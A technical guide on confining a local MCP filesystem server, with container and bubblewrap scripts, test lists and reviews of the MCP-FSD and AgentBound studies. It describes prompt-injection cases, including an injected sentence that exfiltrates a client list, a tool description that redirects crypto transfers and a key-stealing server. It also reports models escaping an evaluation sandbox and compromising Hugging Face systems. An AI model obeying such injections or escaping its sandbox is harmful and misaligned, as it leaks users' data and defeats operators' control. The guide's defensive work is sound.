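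Mounting the Docker socket read-only doesn't help. The read-only option prevents changes to files on the mount, but a program can still connect to the socket and send requests. Docker supports plugins that inspect each request and refuse dangerous ones, but these can fail too. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw that let through requests a plugin would otherwise have denied. Docker fixed it in Engine version 29.3.1.

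Rootless Docker reduces the damage but still exposes Ana's key, because the service runs with her rights. If an agent must build and run containers, it should have its own Docker service inside a virtual machine. Docker Sandboxes works this way, and its Docker service has no connection to the host's.

Other local services can have the same effect. The question to ask about each one is what it will do, with its own rights, for any program that connects:

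| Service | What a connected program may be able to do |
|---|---|
| Podman or another container engine | Start a container that shares the host's files |
| SSH agent | Log in to other machines as Ana |
| Desktop session bus | Start programs as Ana outside the sandbox, or retrieve saved passwords |
| X11 display server | Record keystrokes and type into other windows |

Most of these sockets have a file path, so a file tree without /run and the host's /tmp excludes them. A separate network namespace blocks abstract sockets but not those with a file path, so a container started with `--network none` can still control Docker if Ana has mounted the Docker socket in it.

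### Network access

A local filesystem server that communicates over standard input and output can run without network access, as in the earlier Docker and bubblewrap commands. A compromised server then can't send files directly to an attacker or probe other machines on Ana's home network.

Ana has to install the server beforehand. Many published configurations start it with npx, a Node.js tool that may download the package at launch, and the download fails without a network. Installing it beforehand also keeps a new version from being installed without her knowledge.

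Blocking all network access is much easier to get right than permitting a few destinations. Docker Sandboxes had an allowlist for web traffic, but OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that it didn't cover name lookups, the requests that turn a domain name into an address. A lookup can carry a small amount of data in the name. NVD's *CVE-2026-12539 Detail* reports that Docker Sandboxes also blocked ICMP, the protocol behind ping, when it created a network, but didn't restore the block after Docker's background service restarted.

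How much protection even a complete allowlist gives depends on what the permitted services can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models being evaluated in sandboxes without internet access got online through a permitted package service that was connected to the internet, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

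GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that code in a sandbox may gain the network access of any permitted service it can take over. An agent that installs software may need a package proxy, so GitLab recommends limiting the proxy's outbound connections to the package registries it serves. The proxy should also refuse administrative requests from the sandbox, and its operator should secure it as if it were exposed to the internet.

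None of this applies to a server that only works with Ana's files. If her shell tool needs to download packages, she should give that tool a restricted network connection and leave the filesystem server with no network access.

### Servers that listen on HTTP

Some MCP servers accept requests over HTTP, the protocol of the web, instead of standard input and output. Anyone who can reach the server's port may then be able to call its tools. The address on which the server listens determines who that is:

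| Listening address | Who can connect |
|---|---|
| 0.0.0.0 (all interfaces) | Programs on the laptop and, unless a firewall blocks them, other machines that can reach it |
| 127.0.0.1 (localhost) | Programs on the laptop, under any account |
| No network port (standard input and output) | The program that started the server |

Oliveira and Fiser tested a standalone server for controlling web browsers and used it to read a system file from the container it ran in. The server listened on all network interfaces by default, and they found nine copies exposed on the internet. They recommend binding servers to localhost if they have to use HTTP.

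Other accounts on Ana's laptop can also connect to a server on localhost. If her server runs under her account, user 1000, and accepts requests without authentication, another user could connect and act with her rights on any files the server can access, including those the kernel lets only Ana open. A web page in her browser may also be able to send requests to a local port, so the server should check which website a request came from.

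The server should therefore require a secret token with every request, even on localhost. MCP's specification makes authorization optional, so Ana can't assume that a server requires one. She should keep the token in a file that only she can read rather than on the command line, because other users can often see the arguments of running programs.

Containers complicate the choice of address. A server that listens on 127.0.0.1 inside a container with its own network is unreachable from the host, so people often change it to 0.0.0.0. That is acceptable if Docker publishes the port only on the host's localhost:

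```
-p 127.0.0.1:3000:3000
```

With the shorter `-p 3000:3000`, Docker publishes the port on all of the laptop's interfaces by default. Ana also shouldn't use `--network host`, because the container would then share the laptop's network and could reach every service that listens on localhost.

### File contents that leave through another tool

Suppose Ana's filesystem server has no network, no credentials and no access outside the project, which includes a confidential client list. The attacker's sentence is an instruction to read the list and open a web address that contains the names. The server correctly returns the file, because it is in the allowed directory. The model then passes the contents to a web tool, which sends them out.

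No sandbox around the filesystem server can prevent this, since the server has to return files to the model. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of their agents put the results of different tools into one shared context. NemoClaw's network filter blocked requests to arbitrary websites, but the agent still sent messages to outsiders. Presumably the filter had to allow traffic to the chat service and couldn't distinguish an authorised recipient from an attacker.

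Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call only the data it needs and labelling data by origin, so that code outside the model can block it from being sent. None of the four agents does this yet. Until such controls are common, Ana can avoid combining three things in one session: confidential files, text from strangers, and a tool that can send data out.

The agent doesn't need web, email or chat tools for the summary she asked for, so she can switch them all off. If she later wants it to research something online, she can start a new session without the project. When a task needs both the project and online access, her application should show her the full contents of every outgoing request and ask her to approve it.

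Ana could also leak data later without knowing it. A steered server could copy the client list into an innocent-looking file in the project, and Ana might upload it to a public repository with her next commits unless she notices it when she reviews the changes.

Unless she runs the model on her own computer, the model's provider also receives every file the server returns. She should keep a file out of the project if she isn't willing to send it to the provider.

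## Writing and testing a least-privilege policy

A least-privilege policy lists what a process may read, write, run and contact, and forbids everything else. Ana's policy is short because her filesystem server only needs to read and write /home/ana/project, read its own program files, and exchange messages with her agent application. But one wrong mount could leave her SSH key readable while the agent works normally. Anthropic reports that its engineers put more effort into containment than into any other part of agent security, and that many of their most surprising failures happened there.

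### Inferring what a tool needs

Under the definition that Huang, Tang and colleagues use, a tool has too much access when the files its arguments can reach go beyond the files that its stated purpose and deployment justify. A tester can measure the first set by sending arguments. Servers rarely declare the second set, so the team's system, MCP-FSD, infers it for each tool:

1. It collects the folders named in the server's launch settings.
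2. It finds the tool's arguments that hold paths.
3. A language model drafts a policy from these and the tool's description.
4. MCP-FSD adds paths that the source code needs at run time, such as libraries.
5. It divides the result into folders the tool may change and folders it may only read.

For git_add, the Git server's tool for staging files, this gives read-write access to the repository, read-only access to the program's libraries, and no access to anything else.

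A workspace folder in the launch settings or a path check in the code is strong evidence of what the developer or user intended a tool to do. The tool's name is weak evidence, since a tool called read_build_log presumably reads build logs, but its name doesn't show which folders they are in.

Step 4 can also make the policy too permissive. If the code reads a file it shouldn't, MCP-FSD may assume the code needs that file at run time and allow access to it. The team didn't measure how often the inferred policies are correct.

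### Three tests of one policy

MCP-FSD then places a file with a fake credential outside the policy and a harmless file inside it, and runs three tests:

| Sandbox | Request | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Attack | The response contains the fake credential |
| On | Normal use | The request works and the sandbox blocks nothing |
| On | The same attack | The credential doesn't appear |

Without the first test, an attack that failed because of a mistyped path would look as if the sandbox had blocked it. Without the second, a policy that blocked everything would pass. The third test works best when the response includes the operating system's refusal, because an empty response doesn't show what stopped the attack.

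### What the survey found

The team began with 21,097 servers listed in nine registries, but most of them never reached the final tests.

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Listed in the registries | 21,097 |
| Local, open-source and available to run | 7,222 |
| Triaged after starting successfully | 4,806 |
| Triaged, with file access but no filesystem label | 787 (16.4% of 4,806) |

Many of the 787 servers counted as having a surprising ability may be harmless. For example, a server that gives a model long-term memory has to save that memory somewhere. A language model assigned both the categories and the file-access flags, and nobody checked them against an independent set of labels.

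A separate scan of source code returned results for 4,292 servers and flagged 2,818 of them. About 62% of its 10,304 findings involved a check that an attacker might get around, and 36% involved a missing check. The findings are unconfirmed, and one carelessly written project can produce many of them.

The three tests confirmed 150 cases, each a combination of a tool and a policy. In 136 of them, the fake credential appeared in the unconfined response but not in the confined one. The other 14 were confirmed by different evidence, such as a changed file. The study doesn't report how many candidates were tested, so a failure rate for MCP servers can't be calculated from the 150 cases.

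The 150 cases show that a workable policy exists for many flawed tools, but they don't show how reliable sandboxes are. Huang, Tang and colleagues conclude that operating-system isolation "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries", but they counted a case only if it passed the third test, so any case in which the sandbox failed to stop the attack would have been left out of the total.

The sample is also skewed. Node.js and Python servers make up 97% of those that started, and one registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84%. The filters favoured tools that return file contents, so the study provides little evidence about unauthorised writes. In a separate case, the mcp-architect server used a project id from the caller as part of a path, and the team was able to write a file outside the server's storage folder. The tool's response might not reveal such a write, so a tester has to check the disk.

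The abstract says that disclosure yielded 13 security advisories, but the body says that the team submitted 13 sets of findings to developers and that fixes or vulnerability numbers were still pending at the cut-off. It is therefore safer to describe them as 13 reports than as 13 advisories.

In 144 of the 150 cases, a plain path was enough to reach the outside file, so most tests can probably use one. The other six needed the path to be inside a valid document, such as a Word file or a 3D model, because the tool would otherwise have rejected the input before opening anything.

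### The git_add flaw, CVE-2026-27735

This flaw let two routine Git calls expose a file from outside the repository. The staging tool passed file names to GitPython, a Python library that didn't check where paths containing ".." led. If the file were Ana's SSH key and she committed and uploaded her work without noticing, the key would go to the remote repository.

In the three tests, the unconfined server returned the planted credential, the confined server staged an ordinary file, and the attack on the confined server failed with a permission error. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.14 by calling Git itself, which rejects paths outside the repository. OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026) lists all earlier versions as affected, including 2025.12.18, which Cyata recommended as free of the three flaws it had reported. Anyone still using that version needs to update again. NVD's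 *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026) gives GitHub's severity score of 6.4 out of 10, which seems low for a tool that can expose a private key.

The Git server also needs a different policy from Ana's filesystem server. Staging a file writes to the .git folder, which her filesystem server should only read. If she gave both servers the same policy, either staging would fail or the filesystem server could change Git's settings.

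### AgentBound's permission manifests

With AgentBound, developers declare the permissions a server needs, whereas MCP-FSD infers them from outside. Bühler and colleagues modelled AgentBound on Android, where an app lists the permissions it needs. Each MCP server comes with a manifest, a short file listing which of 18 permissions the server needs, such as reading files, running commands or using the network. At launch, the user chooses the specific folders and web addresses these permissions cover, and AgentBound starts the server in a Docker container with only that access.

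The manifest for Ana's server would list only permission to read and write files. She would still have to choose the folder, and if she chose her home directory, AgentBound would let the server read and write files anywhere in it.

Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 of the 300 most popular servers on PulseMCP. They asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results. About 71 never replied, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The reported accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 out of 21, which leaves out the unfinished discussions. Including them lowers the figure to 17 out of 25, or 68%.

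The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and 28 of the generated manifests matched these exactly. Across all 48, the generated manifests left out 23 permissions and added six unnecessary ones. The unnecessary permissions are more worrying because they give an attacker more access without anyone noticing, while a missing permission usually breaks something and so alerts the user.

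AgentBound was fast enough in the tests, adding about 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, which hardly matters for a server that runs all day.

### Attacks that stay within the permissions

The team tested AgentBound on a server they had written to steal an SSH key, and on 14 attacks from two public collections. It stopped their own server and nine of the 14, although one of the nine combines several attacks and AgentBound stops only some of them. These examples show where the line falls:

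| Attack | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A server reads an SSH key | Yes | The container doesn't include the key |
| A maps server sends its requests to an attacker's address | Yes | The address isn't on the permitted list |
| A tool description directs the agent to a confidential file | Yes | The server has no access to that file |
| A time server's description redirects cryptocurrency transfers | No | A different server is allowed to make transfers, and only the recipient changes |
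| A request smuggles a command into a database query | No | The server is allowed to use the database |

Two of the other three misses were prompt injections that only affected the model, and the third was a server flaw that didn't involve files, the network or other system resources.

A permission restricts which resources a server may use, but it can't ensure that each use is what Ana wanted. Under her policy, the server could still misuse its access by altering a build script or deleting every source file in the project. Since the server can't write to .git, Ana can at least recover anything she has committed.

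AgentBound also installs the server's package before it limits network access, so an installation script in a malicious package could run without those limits. Ana avoids this by building her image in advance from a version she has chosen.

### The complete container command

Ana saves this script as /usr/local/sbin/fileserver. Root owns it, and nobody else can change it. Each comment names the threat that the setting removes or reduces.

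```
#!/bin/bash
P=/home/ana/project
options=(
  --rm -i
  --pull never          # someone else's image with the same name
  --log-driver none     # copies of Ana's files in Docker's log
  --user 1001:1001      # acting as Ana or as root
  --cap-drop ALL        # bypassing file permissions
  --security-opt no-new-privileges  # root through a setuid program
  --read-only           # altering the server's own program
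  --tmpfs /tmp:noexec,nosuid,nodev,size=100m  # unlimited temp files
  --network none        # sending files out, reaching local services
  --memory 512m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 100     # freezing the laptop
  # Sharing only the project: reading the key or other private files
  --mount "type=bind,src=$P,dst=$P"
  # Read-only .git: planting hooks or commands in Git's settings
  --mount "type=bind,src=$P/.git,dst=$P/.git,readonly"
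  # Read-only server list: adding a launch command
  --mount "type=bind,src=$P/.mcp.json,dst=$P/.mcp.json,readonly"
)
exec docker run "${options[@]}" fileserver:2026-10 "$P"
```

Docker applies a system-call filter by default, which reduces the number of kernel flaws a compromised server can exploit. It also passes none of Ana's environment variables to the container unless she specifies them.

The image name includes a version, so Ana decides when the server changes. The script relies on the access-control list she set up earlier to give user 1001 access to the project. If the project has no .mcp.json file, she has to create one with an empty server list, because the container won't start when the source of such a mount is missing. She should protect her editor's settings in the same way if they can specify commands to run.

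Her own account shouldn't have access to Docker's control socket, so she adds a sudo rule for this one script:

```
ana ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/fileserver ""
```

The empty quotation marks mean that Ana can run the script only without arguments. Without them, any program running as Ana could request another mount if the script accepted extra options. Her agent application now launches the server with `sudo -n /usr/local/sbin/fileserver`.

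### The same limits without a container

On a laptop without Docker, this script can replace the other one. It uses systemd-run for the resource limits, setpriv to switch to account 1001, and bubblewrap for the file tree and network.

```
#!/bin/bash
P=/home/ana/project
limits=(-p MemoryMax=512M -p CPUQuota=100% -p TasksMax=100)
account=(--reuid 1001 --regid 1001 --clear-groups --no-new-privs)
sandbox=(
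  --unshare-all         # network access, signals to other programs
  --unshare-user --disable-userns  # reaching more kernel code
  --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv HOME /tmp  # leaked keys
  --ro-bind /usr /usr
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64
  --ro-bind /opt/fileserver /opt/fileserver
  --bind "$P" "$P"
  --ro-bind "$P/.git" "$P/.git"
  --ro-bind "$P/.mcp.json" "$P/.mcp.json"
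  --proc /proc --dev /dev
  --size 104857600 --tmpfs /tmp
  --remount-ro /
)
exec systemd-run --scope --quiet "${limits[@]}" \
  setpriv "${account[@]}" bwrap "${sandbox[@]}" \
  /usr/bin/node /opt/fileserver/index.js "$P"
```

The mounts and limits remove the same threats as their Docker counterparts. Bubblewrap also leaves the server without capabilities, because account 1001 starts with none. The main protection missing is Docker's system-call filter, which Ana would have to supply herself. The script also needs a recent version of bubblewrap and a kernel that lets ordinary users create user namespaces.

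If the administrator has blocked those namespaces, a launcher that applies Landlock rules under account 1001 can still prevent the server from accessing the key. On a Mac, the Sandbox Runtime settings shown earlier are the nearest equivalent, but they don't provide the separate account or the resource limits.

Ana should use the container if she already runs Docker and keeps it updated. Installing Docker only for this server would add a background service with root privileges to her laptop, which the second script avoids.

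### The test list

Ana needs to test the policy with a client that sends tool calls directly to the server. If she asked the agent to read her key instead, the model might decline, and she would learn nothing about the sandbox.

The first round of tests checks the server as a whole, but if the server's path check refuses a request, the request never reaches the kernel's limits. Ana therefore runs every test again with a small test program in place of the server, under the same account, mounts and other limits, to see what a compromised server could do.

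She prepares a fake key in /home/ana/.ssh, a marker file in /home/ana/project-clients, and a link in the project that points to the fake key. These are the results she should see on Linux:

| Test | Through the server's tools | From the test program |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal edit:** change a line in notes.txt | Works, and Ana can still edit the file herself | Works |
| **Sibling directory:** read the marker in project-clients | The path check refuses | "No such file or directory" |
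| **Outward link:** read the fake key through the link | The path check finds no target, treats the link as a new file and allows it, but the read fails with "No such file or directory" | "No such file or directory" |
| **Key file:** read the fake key by its real path | The path check refuses | "No such file or directory" |
| **Read-only mount:** create a file in .git | "Read-only file system" | "Read-only file system" |
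| **Network call:** connect to an outside address by number | The server has no tool for this | "Network is unreachable" |
| **New privileges:** run a root-owned setuid copy of the `id` command | The server has no tool for this | Reports user 1001 with no sign of root |

Following MCP-FSD's first test, Ana should also run each forbidden action outside the sandbox to confirm that it works there. The fake key must be readable, the address must be reachable, and the setuid copy must run with root's rights. She should delete that copy afterwards.

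If the test program gets "Permission denied" for the fake key, a mount is wrong and only permissions protect the key. For the write tests, she should also check the folder on the host, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing changed.

To find hard links to outside files, Ana can run `find /home/ana/project -type f -links +1` and check the results for links that a package manager didn't create.

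A fixed list of checks finds only the holes its author thought of. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, offers *sandbox-probe*, a program that explores a sandbox from the inside and reports what it can reach, including sockets. ControlPlane warns that the program's faster mode skips some folders and may miss sockets there. The program also doesn't stop an agent from rewriting the report, so Ana should start the program herself.

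### What to log and when to test again

Red Hat recommends logging every tool call with its parameters, the time, and the user or session that started it, with sensitive values removed. It also recommends tracking request and error counts, since a burst of failures may be the first sign of an attack. If the server refused five requests for files in .ssh, Ana would have good reason to stop the session and find out which file the model had just read.

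Red Hat has the server write this log. That works for a steered server, but a compromised one can omit entries or add false ones, so Ana's agent application should keep the log in a folder that the server can't write to. The log should contain paths and results but no file contents, which would create a second copy of the data she wants to protect.

The application's record still doesn't include system calls that a compromised server makes on its own. The kernel can log some of these when it blocks them, for example through Landlock's logging options. Red Hat also suggests stopping tools that run too long, perhaps after 30 seconds, and limiting the size of their output.

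The launcher can run the key-file test every time it starts the server, because it takes a fraction of a second. Ana should repeat the whole list when one of these changes:

- the filesystem server or its image
- Docker, bubblewrap or the kernel
- the agent application, or the tools connected to it
- the script, the project's location or the permissions on it

She should also repeat it after replacing the .git folder or the server list, since the mounts that protect them may no longer apply.

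Companies can automate part of this. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, present mcp-sec-audit, a program that checks a server for risky abilities before deployment. It searches the source code for suspicious patterns and can also run the server in a container while monitoring its system calls. A company could use it to reject a code change that gives a server the new ability to run commands.

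On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search flagged both Python servers and none of the seven in JavaScript, so it wouldn't help with Ana's Node.js server. Running the servers flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, despite having different flaws, and the evaluation included no safe servers for comparison. The score may partly reflect what any Node.js server does when it starts. The researchers also say that the program gives generic advice and doesn't produce a ready-to-use configuration.

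### Comparing the published advice

The published guides mostly agree on the basics, which are to share few folders, make them read-only where possible, and cut off the network when the server doesn't need it. Their differences often reflect who wrote them.

Anthropic's guide gives the most complete container command. The command runs the whole agent inside the container and adds a socket for reaching a proxy. Ana's filesystem server doesn't need the socket. The guide rates the isolation of containers as "setup dependent" and that of gVisor and virtual machines as "excellent" if they are set up correctly.

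Stacklok sells software for running MCP servers, and its open-source program ToolHive starts them in containers. Of these guides, only Stacklok's *Filesystem MCP server guide* covers the server Ana uses. It recommends blocking all outbound connections and sharing only the necessary folders. It also notes that most code editors can already access the working directory, so the server is mainly useful for files elsewhere or for agents without their own file access. If Ana's agent application has good file tools and she can confine the application, she should consider removing the server, which would leave her one less program to protect.

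Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) wrote *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* for companies with many users and servers. They work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which sell compliance and security products. Their plan includes sandboxed servers, a private list of approved servers, and a gateway, which is a central program that checks messages between agents and servers. A gateway can stop a suspicious tool call and record who made it, but it doesn't replace the sandbox because it can't detect a compromised server opening a file directly.

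Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* makes a more modest claim about its results. The setup is meant to stop an agent from reading stored passwords, following injected instructions or using keys left in environment variables. The guide states that this doesn't eliminate the risk but "reduces it to the project tree", which is also true of Ana's deployment.

### A proposal for scoring sandboxes

The blogger georgebuilds published *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* in March 2026 to help buyers compare products, which none of these guides lets them do. It rates products on seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for how hard it is to bypass and another from 0 to 3 for how finely the user can adjust it.

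The strength scale is the most useful part. A score of 1 means that the program can ignore the limit, as with a request to use a certain proxy. A score of 2 means that software enforces the limit, and 3 means that the kernel enforces it permanently. A score of 4 means that the thing to attack is absent from the sandbox. Ana's container would get about 3 for files and 4 for the network, because it has no network device. Her path check alone would get 2 at best.

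A user can combine products by taking the higher score in each layer, but only if both products control the same programs. The taxonomy gives Claude Code 3 for strength and 3 for adjustability in the file layer, although its sandbox covers shell commands and not local MCP servers. Ana therefore can't find out whether her filesystem server can read her key by combining that score with another product's.

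The scores also need checking. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, praises the proposal but notes that nearly all the scores come from documentation, not hands-on tests. It also finds no score for how quickly a warning reaches a person or for what happens after a sandbox fails, such as replacing stolen credentials.

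The writer then tried to score the sandbox that OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, but the public reports left out most of the details needed to do so. The first version of the taxonomy is labeled as awaiting community review and open to corrections. Until someone has tested the products, the seven layers are more useful as a list of questions to ask a vendor than as a ranking.
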